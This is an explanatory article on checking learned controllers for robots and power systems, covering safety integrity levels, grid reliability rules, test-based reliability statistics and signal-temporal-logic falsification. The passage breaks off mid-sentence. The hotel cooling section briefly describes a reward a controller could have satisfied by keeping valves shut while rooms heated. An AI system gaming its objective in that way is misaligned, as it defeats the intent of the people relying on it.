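# Verification and validation of learning-enabled controllers in robotics and energy systems

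## Learned controllers in robots and energy systems, and what checking them means

A learned controller is software that operates a physical machine and that engineers fit to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Most are neural networks. Researchers and companies have built them for cars, drones, air conditioning and power electronics, often because the physics is hard to model or the model takes too long to solve. Checking a learned controller means gathering evidence that the machine will behave acceptably under its control, and the usual ways of checking software work poorly for this.

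A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the software that senses and controls it. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) uses the term learning-enabled component for any part of such a system produced by machine learning. The recurring examples will be a quadrotor, which is a small aircraft with four rotors, and an inverter, which turns direct current from a solar panel or battery into alternating current and can help regulate the voltage of the network it feeds.

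### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system being controlled, and its state is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment. A quadrotor's state usually has twelve numbers, three each for position, velocity, tilt and rotation rate. Control runs in a cycle. Sensors measure the state x, and the controller computes an action u = π(x), where the policy π is the rule that turns states into actions. The plant then moves to a new state x′ = f(x, u), where f represents the physics. One sampling period later, the sensors measure again.

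For the quadrotor's height alone, a controller might command an upward acceleration u = 2e − v, where e is the distance still to climb, in metres, and v is the climbing speed. With half a metre to go and a speed of 0.2 m/s, u = 2(0.5) − 0.2 = 0.8 m/s². If the cycle repeats every 0.02 seconds, the next state is e = 0.5 − 0.02(0.2) = 0.496 and v = 0.2 + 0.02(0.8) = 0.216, and the controller then commands 0.776 m/s².

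Connected in this way, the plant and controller form a closed loop. Each action changes the state on which the next one depends, so a small error can die out over a few hundred cycles or grow until the aircraft falls, and a single action is not enough to tell which will happen.

The sampling period depends on the plant. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller that runs every five minutes. The controller in *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had to respond within microseconds. It reads six numbers (two voltage errors, two voltages and two currents) and returns a pair of voltage commands.

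### Inside a small network

A neural network is one way to represent π. Each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Four such neurons are enough for a working voltage controller. Inverters can follow a Volt-Var curve, a fixed rule that sets how much reactive power the inverter supplies at each voltage. Reactive power flows back and forth without delivering net energy; supplying it tends to raise the local voltage and absorbing it tends to lower it. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses a curve on which the inverter rests while the voltage v is within 2% of its nominal value and reaches its limit at 10% above or below. As a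 share q of full output, that is

q = [max(0, 0.98 − v) − max(0, 0.90 − v) − max(0, v − 1.02) + max(0, v − 1.10)] / 0.08

An engineer can read the controller's entire behaviour from this one line. At v = 0.94, only the first neuron is active, and q = 0.04/0.08, which is half of full output. At v = 1.00, all four neurons output zero.

A trained network is harder to interpret than the curve. The one in the same comparison has two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 256 ReLU neurons each, with 65,536 weights between those two layers alone. It performed about as well as the curve. Under mild loading, the average voltage fell below 95% of nominal in 6 hours with either controller, compared with 13 in the baseline case. When constraints from the electric vehicles were included, the count was 12 hours for the network and 11 for the curve. Under heavy loading, neither controller reduced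 the count from 17 hours.

### Where the weights come from

Engineers find the weights in one of two ways, or alternate between them. In imitation learning, they record the states xᵢ an expert encountered and the actions uᵢ the expert took, then adjust the weights until the network π reproduces those actions, for instance by minimising the sum of ‖π(xᵢ) − uᵢ‖² over the recordings. Xiang and colleagues describe networks for driving, trained this way on camera images and a human driver's steering angles.

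Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a number called the reward after every step. Training increases the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly less than 1, so earlier rewards count more than later ones. Ali and colleagues set γ to 0.98 for their hotel, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 steps, or about four hours.

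Yang and colleagues used both methods. They first trained a large "teacher" network by reinforcement learning on a simulated circuit. Its reward falls with voltage error, current above a maximum, harmonic distortion above 5%, and any rise in an energy-like quantity that combines voltage error and changes in current. They then trained a smaller "student" network to copy the teacher. Recordings of an inverter consist mostly of calm operation, so the team gave extra weight to the moments when the voltage fluctuates. They tested the result on kilowatt-scale laboratory hardware that supplies a stand-alone network rather than a public grid.

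Penalizing excess current in the reward discourages it during training, but the trained network can still command it. Traditional controllers often contain a separate block that clips the signal to a set limit. In *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026) looked for such blocks in 62 controllers from Simulink, a graphical tool for designing control systems. They found them in 32.3% of the traditional controllers and 12.9% of the AI-enabled ones. This gap is less meaningful than it looks because 23 of the 31 AI-enabled controllers share a single template that has no such blocks. Four of the other eight have them.

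### Roles a learned component can play

A learned network can do jobs other than direct control, such as perception. A quadrotor, for example, may use one to estimate its position from camera images and leave control to a conventional controller. In cars, software may identify lanes, signs and pedestrians before choosing an action, or a network may map the image directly to a steering command.

A neural network can also quickly approximate a physical calculation. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding the cheapest generator settings that keep every line within its limits. ERCOT manages about 90% of the Texas electric load and has to restrict how much it studies in real time because this calculation is slow, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), which lists machine learning as a possible remedy.

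Forecasting is the most established role. ERCOT uses learned models to predict how much energy the batteries on its system will hold, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and in longer steps for the week ahead.

The effect of a mistake depends on the learned component's role. A bad forecast does harm only if a person or a program acts on it, whereas a bad command from a learned quadrotor controller goes straight to the rotors. Perception is a more difficult case because even a flawless controller can fly the quadrotor into a wall if perception gives it a false state.

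### Where learned components act, and where they only advise

Vehicles with learned components already operate in public. *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models* (Zheng, Mok and colleagues, 2024) cites Waymo's cars, Tesla's Autopilot and the delivery drones of Wing and Zipline, and identifies perception and planning as critical learned components in driving.

In energy systems, learned controllers generally operate equipment directly in buildings but only give advice on the grid. BetaKit's *Trane and BrainBox AI open Montréal lab to cut energy waste* describes commercial software that starts cooling early before a hot day and turns down the chillers when a crowd leaves. The supplier has more than 68,000 buildings on its network and reports savings of up to 25% of utility costs, based on its own figures.

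Published trials are smaller. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which a learned controller ran real home heating and cooling at a control level above the thermostat. It recommends discarding training data from moments when the equipment did not do what the controller had chosen. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a two-month trial in which a learned controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based one without using more energy. It also cites an older count by Wang and Hong, who found that only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies on buildings had run a controller in a real building.

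The hotel controller is still running in shadow on 104 cooling units, logging the valve positions it would have chosen while the existing system controls the valves. After sixty days of replay, Ali and colleagues judged the controller fit to take control, but they caution that only a pilot in which it moves the valves can show that it does better. Data centres are in a similar position. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that operators of very large ones have used learned models to tune cooling set points, while *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in production-scale centres as being at an early stage.

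On the grid, learned software mostly informs people. ERCOT forecasts with it and is building a tool to catch errors in market prices. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds tools that support operators and speed up studies of new grid connections. Letting learned software control the grid looks further off. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that researchers built with European grid operators, observes that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with the grid's hard physical limits and long horizons. AI may also cause problems for the system as a whole. RAND researchers ran thousands of grid simulations and found that performance slipped once enough operators had AI, because those without it could not keep up with the others' unexpected moves. *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*,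 in T&D World, reports that EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, is preparing a common toolkit for judging whether an AI system is ready for critical grid use.

### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that a system meets its written specification, a precise statement of what it must always or never do. Validation means showing that the specification and the model fit the real machine and its use.

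The hotel project shows why both are necessary. Ali and colleagues gave no reward for using less energy than the target, because such a reward would have let a controller meet its stated objective by keeping the valve shut while the rooms heated up. They also retired their first simulator, which they had built from the building's records. In those records, open valves coincided with hot rooms because the old controller opened valves when rooms were hot. For some units, the simulator had reversed cause and effect, so that opening a valve made the room hotter. A safety proof on that simulator would not have applied to the real building.

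A guarantee also needs an operating domain, the range of conditions for which the system's designers claim it, such as winds up to a certain speed or voltages between 0.85 and 1.15 times nominal. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) separates checks of the network alone, where the specification restricts the network's outputs, from checks of the closed loop, where it restricts the states of the plant. "Never absorb reactive power when the voltage is low" can be checked on the network alone, but proving that "the voltage always recovers within two seconds" requires accounting for the plant's physics.

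Ordinary software checks help little with either. A reviewer can read the code that evaluates a network, but that code is a short loop of multiplications that is the same for a good controller and a terrible one, because a controller's behaviour depends on its weights. Branch coverage, the share of a program's decision points that tests have exercised both ways, fails for the same reason, since a few inputs can exercise all of the code. Some researchers have instead tried counting the neurons that tests activate. Tran and Xiang describe DeepTest, a tool that varies rain, fog and lighting in driving images to activate as many neurons as possible.

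The four-neuron curve shows that tests can activate every neuron and still miss an error. Two tests, at v = 0.85 and v = 1.15, together activate all four neurons and return the correct outputs, +1 and −1. If the first two constants in the formula are changed from 0.98 and 0.90 to 1.00 and 0.92, both tests still pass, but the inverter supplies an eighth of its full output at v = 0.99, where it should supply none.

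The alternative is to reason about all inputs in a range at once. For the correct curve, suppose the specification is that q never drops below zero while v lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Over that range the first neuron outputs between 0.03 and 0.13, the second between 0 and 0.05, and the other two output zero. If we treat the two active neurons as independent, q must lie between (0.03 − 0.05)/0.08 = −0.25 and (0.13 − 0)/0.08 = 1.625. The true range is 0.375 to 1. The wider interval is an over-approximation, a bound certain to contain every true behaviour and possibly others.

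A method that relies on such bounds is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved. A lower bound above zero would have proved the specification. Here the bound is not above zero, so the method cannot prove the property, even though it is true. A complete method, given enough time, always proves or refutes the property. In this example, splitting the voltage range at 0.90 and recomputing the bounds for each half would be enough to prove it.

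Engineers draw on four kinds of evidence. They can search for failures by steering a simulator towards runs that break the specification. One such run disproves the claim that the controller meets its specification, but finding none proves little. They can also count failures over many trials to put a statistical bound on the failure rate, which takes more trials the rarer failures have to be. A third option is to look for a proof, which covers every case in its range but holds for a model of the machine. Zheng and colleagues judged in 2024 that the available tools could not handle industrial systems that combine several kinds of sensor. Finally, engineers can supervise the controller in operation with a simpler trusted program that overrides it near a limit. Xiang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect that every part of an autonomous system would ever be verified, and considered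 this kind of supervision among the most promising approaches.

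## How reliable robots and power systems have to be

How much evidence a learned controller needs depends on how rarely it may fail. Machinery standards set numerical limits on how often a protective function may fail. Grid rules instead set numerical limits on how often customers may lose supply, and they specify which faults the network must survive.

### Safety levels for machinery

A safety function is an action that protects people from a hazard, such as stopping a robot arm when someone opens the gate to its work area. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act. A robot that stops for no reason has also failed, but not dangerously.

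Two international standards grade safety functions by their dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machines, has five performance levels (PLs), a to e. The table combines the SIL ranges in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* with the PL ranges in a 2017 handbook by IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. A newer German edition of the handbook gives the same PL ranges for the 2023 version of ISO 13849.

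| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

At 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, one machine running continuously would average one such failure every 114 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would average almost nine a year.

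The hourly scale applies to functions that a machine needs more than once a year. For rarer demands, such as an emergency shutdown at a chemical plant, IEC 61508 limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives the upper limits as one failure in 10 demands for SIL 1, one in 100 for SIL 2, one in 1,000 for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4. ISO 13849 has no equivalent limits because its scope excludes rarely needed functions (ISO, 2023). Machine builders may use IEC 62061 instead of ISO 13849. *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes IEC 62061 as a machinery version of IEC 61508. It has the same hourly ranges but stops at SIL 3, according to Pilz's *IEC 62061*.

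A designer using ISO 13849 answers three questions to find the performance level a safety function needs. Could the injury be permanent or fatal? Do people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, or spend over a twentieth of the operating time there? Could they get out of the way? IFA gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine that could sever a hand, where the operator reaches under the blade in every cycle and could not react in time. The safety function needs PL e. If the operator reached in only occasionally, it would need PL d.

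The PL also depends on how the designer defines the function, because the failure rates of its parts add up. Suppose that opening a gate stops five motors, that the gate sensor and the control logic each fail dangerously at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and that each motor's drive fails dangerously at 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or PL c. If only two of the motors can hurt a person at the gate, IFA recommends counting only those two. The total then falls to 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or PL d, with no change to the hardware.

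Industrial robots usually need PL d or SIL 2, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Their standard, ISO 10218, used to require PL d for every safety function and a design in which no single fault disables the function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition instead gives each function a default level. The protective stop and the 250 mm/s limit in reduced-speed mode default to PL d or SIL 2. The emergency stop, a backup for when other safeguards fail, defaults to PL c or SIL 1. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only PL b. Designers may depart from the defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment.

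### Where learned software fits in

The hourly rates cover random hardware failures, such as a relay that sticks. IFA classes software errors as systematic failures, which are design flaws that appear whenever certain conditions occur. ISO 13849 addresses them with development requirements that get stricter at higher levels, so a low calculated failure rate alone does not earn a PL.

A neural network's mistakes are systematic too, because fixed weights always give the same output for the same input. Component catalogues don't list a failure rate for these mistakes, but a rate is still meaningful because the inputs that cause them arrive at unpredictable times.

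Voting on a third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification on artificial intelligence among the changes to its scope. In the draft published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies directly to one class of AI software and to a second class only in combination with the specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

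### Limits for power systems

A power system is adequate if it has enough generation to meet demand even when some plants are out of service. The usual North American target is one day in ten years, meaning planners accept an expected shortfall on 0.1 days per year. Great Britain counts hours instead and accepts three expected hours of shortfall per year. In 2024 Texas adopted a rule that allows one outage in ten years and limits how long any outage may last and how much load it may affect.

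Planners use a model to calculate the expected number of shortfall days a year. Suppose a small system has three 100 MW generators, each independently out of service 5% of the time, and demand reaches 200 MW on 20 days a year. Supply falls short on those days if two or more generators are out, which has a probability of 3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³ = 0.00725. Over 20 days, this gives 0.145 expected shortfall days a year, so the system misses the target. A fourth identical generator would cut the figure to about 0.01.

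The calculation assumes that generators fail independently, but in February 2021 cold weather disabled many Texas power plants and much of their gas supply at once. A 2025 US Department of Energy report, cited in Utility Dive's *Reliability*, found that rising demand and plant retirements could make blackouts 100 times more likely by 2030.

Under the N-1 rule, a power system of N elements must stay within its limits after suddenly losing any one of them, whether a generator, a line or a transformer. If three identical lines can each carry 100 MW into a city, the operator may send only 200 MW through them, so that two can carry the full load if the third fails. After a fault, the operator has to restore this margin, because another fault could come at any time. North American rules allow at most 30 minutes to do this when exceeding a limit could start a cascade of failures. If a learned model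 proposes generator settings for a grid with 1,000 elements, those settings therefore have to keep the grid within its limits in 1,001 situations, with everything working and after each of the 1,000 possible losses.

A power grid's frequency shows whether generation matches consumption. When consumption exceeds generation, spinning generators slow down and the frequency falls. Continental Europe runs at 50 Hz, and the EU's System Operation Guideline (2017) sets a normal band of 0.05 Hz either side. The frequency may be outside that band for up to 15,000 minutes a year, about 3% of the time. Operators plan for the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, after which the frequency may deviate by at most 0.8 Hz briefly and 0.2 Hz once it settles. At 49 Hz, relays begin disconnecting customers automatically.

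Voltage limits depend on the part of the network. Under the same EU guideline, continental lines between 110 and 300 kV may run at 90% to 111.8% of their reference voltage. For homes and small businesses, the European standard EN 50160 requires 95% of the ten-minute average voltages in any week to lie within 10% of nominal. A week has 1,008 such averages, so up to 50 may fall outside that range. The American standard ANSI C84.1 normally requires the voltage at the customer's connection to stay within 5% of nominal, the threshold that the electric-vehicle comparison of learned and rule-based controllers used.

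Nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when its measurements leave a permitted range, must meet much stricter requirements. US rules require that no single failure disable the protection and that it keep working when the plant's ordinary control system fails. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation does not normally accept a claim that redundant channels will fail together less than once in 100,000 demands, a figure it considers the best that data can support even for a simple system. To achieve higher reliability, designers add a second system built differently. If the first system fails on one demand in 10,000 and an independent second system fails on one in 1,000, a reactor that needs one shutdown a year would see both fail together once in ten million years. This is about 10⁻¹¹ per hour, a hundredth of the lowest rate in the SIL 4 range.

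### How far a failure can spread

A robot can usually injure only people within its reach. The three questions in ISO 13849 include how severe an injury could be and how likely a person is to escape it, but not how many people one failure could hurt. Cutting the power makes most robot arms safe.

A grid has no equivalent safe state, because losing power is itself harmful and each disconnection can push the remaining equipment past its limits. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, high voltage caused generators to disconnect, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect.

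Identical software can cause this kind of trouble because the N-1 rule considers the loss of one element at a time. If 10,000 inverters run the same learned controller, a rare voltage pattern may make them all disconnect at once, although each is too small to matter alone. Large consumers already pose a similar problem. Utility Dive reports that NERC, the body responsible for North American grid reliability, issued its highest-level alert in May 2026 after data centres unexpectedly disconnected from the grid or rapidly changed their demand. NERC found that the organisations running the grid generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads.

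### The cost of proving a rate by testing

Suppose engineers want to show by testing alone that a controller fails dangerously less than λ times per hour. If the true rate is constant at λ, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), and a higher rate makes a clean test even less likely. To limit the chance that such a controller passes to 5%, they need

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

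To show that a robot meets a target of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, testers need three million hours of operation without one. A single robot would take 342 years, while 1,000 identical robots would need 3,000 hours each, or about four months. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same fleet would need 342 years. If a dangerous failure occurs, the test has to be longer.

The 95% confidence level means that a controller whose failure rate is λ or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular controller's failure rate is below λ, which also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

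The same reasoning applies to functions that act only on demand. Showing that a protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Showing that a grid meets its adequacy target of less than one shortfall in ten years would take 30 years without a shortfall, and the generators and demand would change in that time.

The 3/λ rule also assumes, among other things, that the software does not change during the test. A developer who retrains the network every 30 days collects 720,000 hours per version from 1,000 robots, which is only enough to show a rate below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Hours from earlier versions count only if the developer can argue that the new version is at least as safe.

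Reliability estimates from test hours also assume that test conditions match those of actual use. A million hours of quadrotor flight in calm air provide little evidence of how the controller handles gusts, and a robot moved from warehouses to hospitals will encounter people who behave differently. Someone also has to notice the failures. An inverter that responds wrongly to a fault may cause no visible harm if nearby inverters compensate.

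Machines that share an environment may not fail independently, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a grid disturbance strikes a region once in ten years and makes every inverter there misbehave. Testing 1,000 inverters in that region for 3,000 hours produces three million device-hours, but the disturbance has only about a 3% chance of occurring during the test. A test with no failures would mostly show that nothing unusual happened in those four months.

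### The 1993 arguments

Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued against relying on tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which was mainly about aircraft software. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so a single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

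Butler and Finelli also considered whether redundancy could avoid the problem. If two programs fail independently, engineers can test each one to a modest level and multiply their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli objected that independence is also a claim about very rare events. To measure how often both programs fail together, engineers would have to run the pair for about as long as the test they had hoped to avoid. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already run 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases and found that several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

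Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates a prior belief. If engineers start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible and then observe T failure-free hours, the probability of another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). This is one half when t equals T, so a robot fleet that has run for three million hours without failure has an even chance of running for another three million without one.

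They also examined other kinds of evidence, such as a good development process and success with similar products, and judged that none could support claims as extreme as 10⁻⁹. Fixing the bugs that tests reveal has diminishing returns because the remaining ones appear less and less often. Both papers argue that nobody could know from tests that a given program is that reliable, though neither claims that such software cannot exist.

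The arguments do not rule out testing at lower levels of reliability. If the assumptions hold, a fleet of 1,000 robots can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in less than two weeks of continuous operation. Demonstrating PL d takes the same fleet months, and demonstrating PL e takes more than three years, during which the software must not change.

### Ways around the limit

Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing, but only if it is strong. Suppose engineers have a proof that a controller never fails dangerously in its operating domain, and they are 90% sure that the proof and its model of the machine are right. The least favourable way to treat the other 10% is to assume a failure rate of exactly λ. After T clean hours, the probability that the controller is bad is

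0.1e^(−λT) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λT))

For λ = 10⁻⁶, this falls to 5% after about 750,000 hours, a quarter of the time needed with tests alone. If the engineers were only 50% sure of the proof, they would still need 2.9 million hours. If they were 95% sure, they would need no test hours, but they would have to justify that confidence.

Redundancy helps to the extent that failures are independent. If three controllers vote and each fails independently with probability 10⁻⁴ in a given hour, the probability that at least two fail in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If instead 1% of each controller's failures affect all three at once, the probability of a shared failure is 10⁻⁶, about 30 times higher. Networks trained on the same data are likely to fail on some of the same inputs, so using three copies or near-copies may add little reliability.

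For conventional hardware, ISO 13849 uses a checklist to address failures that share a cause. According to IFA, redundant designs must score at least 65 of 100 points for measures against such failures. Redundancy is not always required. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) describes a draft of the standard that would have accepted SIL 2 without redundancy if the dangerous-failure rate was below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

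The most practical approach is to move the safety function out of the learned controller and into a small part that engineers can verify. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed a related design with one complex channel and one channel simple enough that it may have no faults. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel has any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two figures is valid even if the channels do not fail independently, but the 1% figure has to be believable, and an error in the shared specification could affect both channels.

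Process plants already separate control from protection. For a control system with no safety rating, HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, accepts no claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in 11 years. If an independent protection system fails on one demand in 100, dangerous outcomes occur at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ per hour. The control system can then use a learned controller, provided that it fails at a rate of no more than 10⁻⁵ per hour and shares no vulnerable parts with the protection system.

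The same protection system is not enough for a learned controller that needs it to intervene every day. At 1/24 demands per hour, it would fail to prevent a dangerous event about once every 100 days. The protection must now be rated on the hourly scale and reach PL d or better on its own. For a robot arm, this may take little more than a speed monitor and a switch that cuts the power. A quadrotor cannot safely switch off in mid-air, so its protection also needs a backup controller that can land it, and failures of that controller and its sensors count towards the protection's failure rate.

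## Stating requirements precisely and searching simulations for violations

Engineers have to define a dangerous failure before they can count such failures or prove that none occur. "The frequency must stay above the limit after a generator trips" is too vague for a computer to check because it doesn't specify the limit, how long the rule applies, or whether the frequency must also recover. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for writing such requirements as formulas about signals that change over time. Given a formula and a recording of a run, a program can compute whether the run passed and by what margin. A search algorithm can then use the margin to look for runs that fail.

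### From a sentence to a formula

The smallest STL formula is a comparison such as f ≥ 59.5, where f is the grid frequency in hertz. Three operators add time: G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Each takes a window in seconds, written here as a subscript. With an illustrative limit of 59.5 Hz, a window of 30 seconds, and a clock that starts when the generator trips, the requirement becomes

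G₀₋₃₀ (f ≥ 59.5)

Suppose the frequency f in one simulated run starts at 60 Hz, falls to 59.62 Hz after four seconds, then climbs steadily to 59.93 Hz at 20 seconds and 59.94 Hz at 30. The margin at each moment is f − 59.5. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, so the run's robustness is 59.62 − 59.5 = 0.12 Hz. If the lowest frequency had been 59.47 Hz, the robustness would have been −0.03 Hz, indicating a violation.

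The other operators follow similar rules:

| Formula | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A is false | that of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two |
| G A | A holds throughout the window | the lowest value of A's robustness in the window |
| F A | A holds at some moment in the window | the highest value of A's robustness in the window |
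| A U B | B holds at some moment in the window, and A holds until then | the highest value, over those moments, of the smaller of B's robustness then and A's lowest robustness so far |

Operators can also nest. The formula F₀₋₂₀ G₀₋₁₀ (f ≥ 59.9) means that within 20 seconds the frequency must begin a stretch of at least ten seconds at 59.9 Hz or more. In the example run, the best such stretch starts at 20 seconds, and the robustness is 0.03 Hz. Requiring both formulas gives the smaller of their two robustness values, again 0.03 Hz. The "until" formula (f ≥ 59.5) U₅₋₃₀ (f ≥ 59.9) requires the frequency to stay at or above 59.5 Hz until some moment between 5 and 30 seconds when it is at least 59.9 Hz. Its robustness is 0.04 Hz.

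Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a nested formula for a wind turbine: G₃₀₋₆₃₀ F₀₋₅ (|θ − θ*| ≤ 1.6). The blade angle θ may differ from its commanded value θ* by more than 1.6 degrees for no longer than five seconds at a time.

Robustness is harder to interpret when a formula mixes units. If a run has a frequency margin of 0.12 Hz and a voltage margin of 0.03 times nominal, "and" returns the smaller number, 0.03, which gives a search no information about the frequency. The tool ForeSee avoids comparing margins in different units by computing margins for some parts of the formula and treating the rest as true or false.

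### Searching for a failing run

Falsification uses simulation to search for a run that violates the formula φ. The program picks a starting state x₀ and a disturbance w, simulates the closed loop, and computes the robustness ρ(φ, M(x₀, w)), where M is the simulator. If the robustness is negative, the run is a counterexample and the program stops. Otherwise an optimizer uses the results so far to pick the next x₀ and w, trying to minimise the robustness.

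The optimizer needs the margin because a "pass" alone doesn't show how close a run came to violating the requirement. For example, losing 300 MW of generation might leave a margin of 0.12 Hz, and losing 340 MW might leave 0.06 Hz. Both runs pass, but if the trend is linear, the margin reaches zero at 380 MW, so the optimizer might try 390 MW next.

A disturbance that varies over time has infinitely many possible shapes, so tools describe it with a few numbers. In one standard benchmark, a car with an automatic transmission must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes 50 seconds of driving with seven throttle values and three brake values, interpolating between them. If the car never brakes and the throttle is fully open for the first three values and closed afterwards,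 its speed peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, for a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout raises the peak to 120.2, which violates the requirement.

Simulated annealing is a common optimizer for this search. It makes a random change to the current input and keeps the change if the robustness falls. If the robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), which helps it escape local minima. The "temperature" T shrinks during the search. A change that raises the robustness by 0.05 has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 0.1 and less than a 1% chance when T is 0.01.

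### Choosing what to simulate next

Random search ignores earlier results and works well when failures are common. Evolutionary search simulates a batch of inputs, keeps those closest to violating the requirement, and draws the next batch near them. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. It then uses both to choose the next input to simulate, looking for low robustness.

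Gradient-based search calculates how the robustness changes with each input and adjusts the inputs to lower it. This requires a differentiable simulator. The method also works poorly with robustness because the minimum in "always" depends on a single moment, and a small change in the inputs can switch which moment that is. Smooth approximations of the minimum help, but a run that fails on the approximation still needs checking against the exact formula.

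*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools in the newest edition of an annual falsification competition. Each tool ran ten times per requirement, generally with up to 1,500 simulations per run. The table shows some results for the car's speed limit when the throttle and brake change in steps.

| Search method | Tool | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations in those runs |
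|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | – | 0 of 10 | – |
| Bayesian optimization | Ψ-TaLiRo | 5 of 10 | 1,132 |
| Tree search with an evolutionary optimizer | ForeSee | 8 of 10 | 473 |
| Reinforcement learning | CRLFal | 10 of 10 | 31 |
| Language model | GLLMPro | 10 of 10 | 1 |

Khandait and colleagues named no winner, and the comparison is rough. For example, Ψ-TaLiRo spread its 1,500 simulations over all the car's requirements, while CRLFal used at most 100. Random search did well elsewhere, finding a violation of the car's engine-speed limit after about 19 simulations on average.

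The names help explain the language model's perfect score, because anyone who reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed" can guess the answer. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues withheld the names and the formula from a small language model, it needed 25 simulations on average and failed in one run of ten. When given both, it needed 1.4. Their full method, with a larger model, ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements. But on a neural network that levitates a magnet, it found a violation within 100 simulations in only one run of ten, whereas random search succeeded every time, after 39 simulations on average. The method was also slow, taking about 82 seconds per attempt on the car.

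Signals that change in jumps can leave the search with no slope to follow. For some requirements on the car's gear changes, the robustness stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5, for most inputs. The same could happen with a learned building controller that only switches chillers on and off.

### Cheaper stand-ins for the system

A detailed simulation can take hours, so many tools fit a fast approximation, called a surrogate, to a few simulation runs and search the surrogate for violations. The surrogate may be a decision tree, a neural network or a set of linear equations. The tools replay any violation they find on the original simulator. If the violation does not occur there, they refit the surrogate with the new data and search again.

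Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, replace only the learned controller. In a simulated self-driving car, they found that running the network took 79% of the search time. Their tool, Synthify, fits a short program to the network's behaviour, which for this car is

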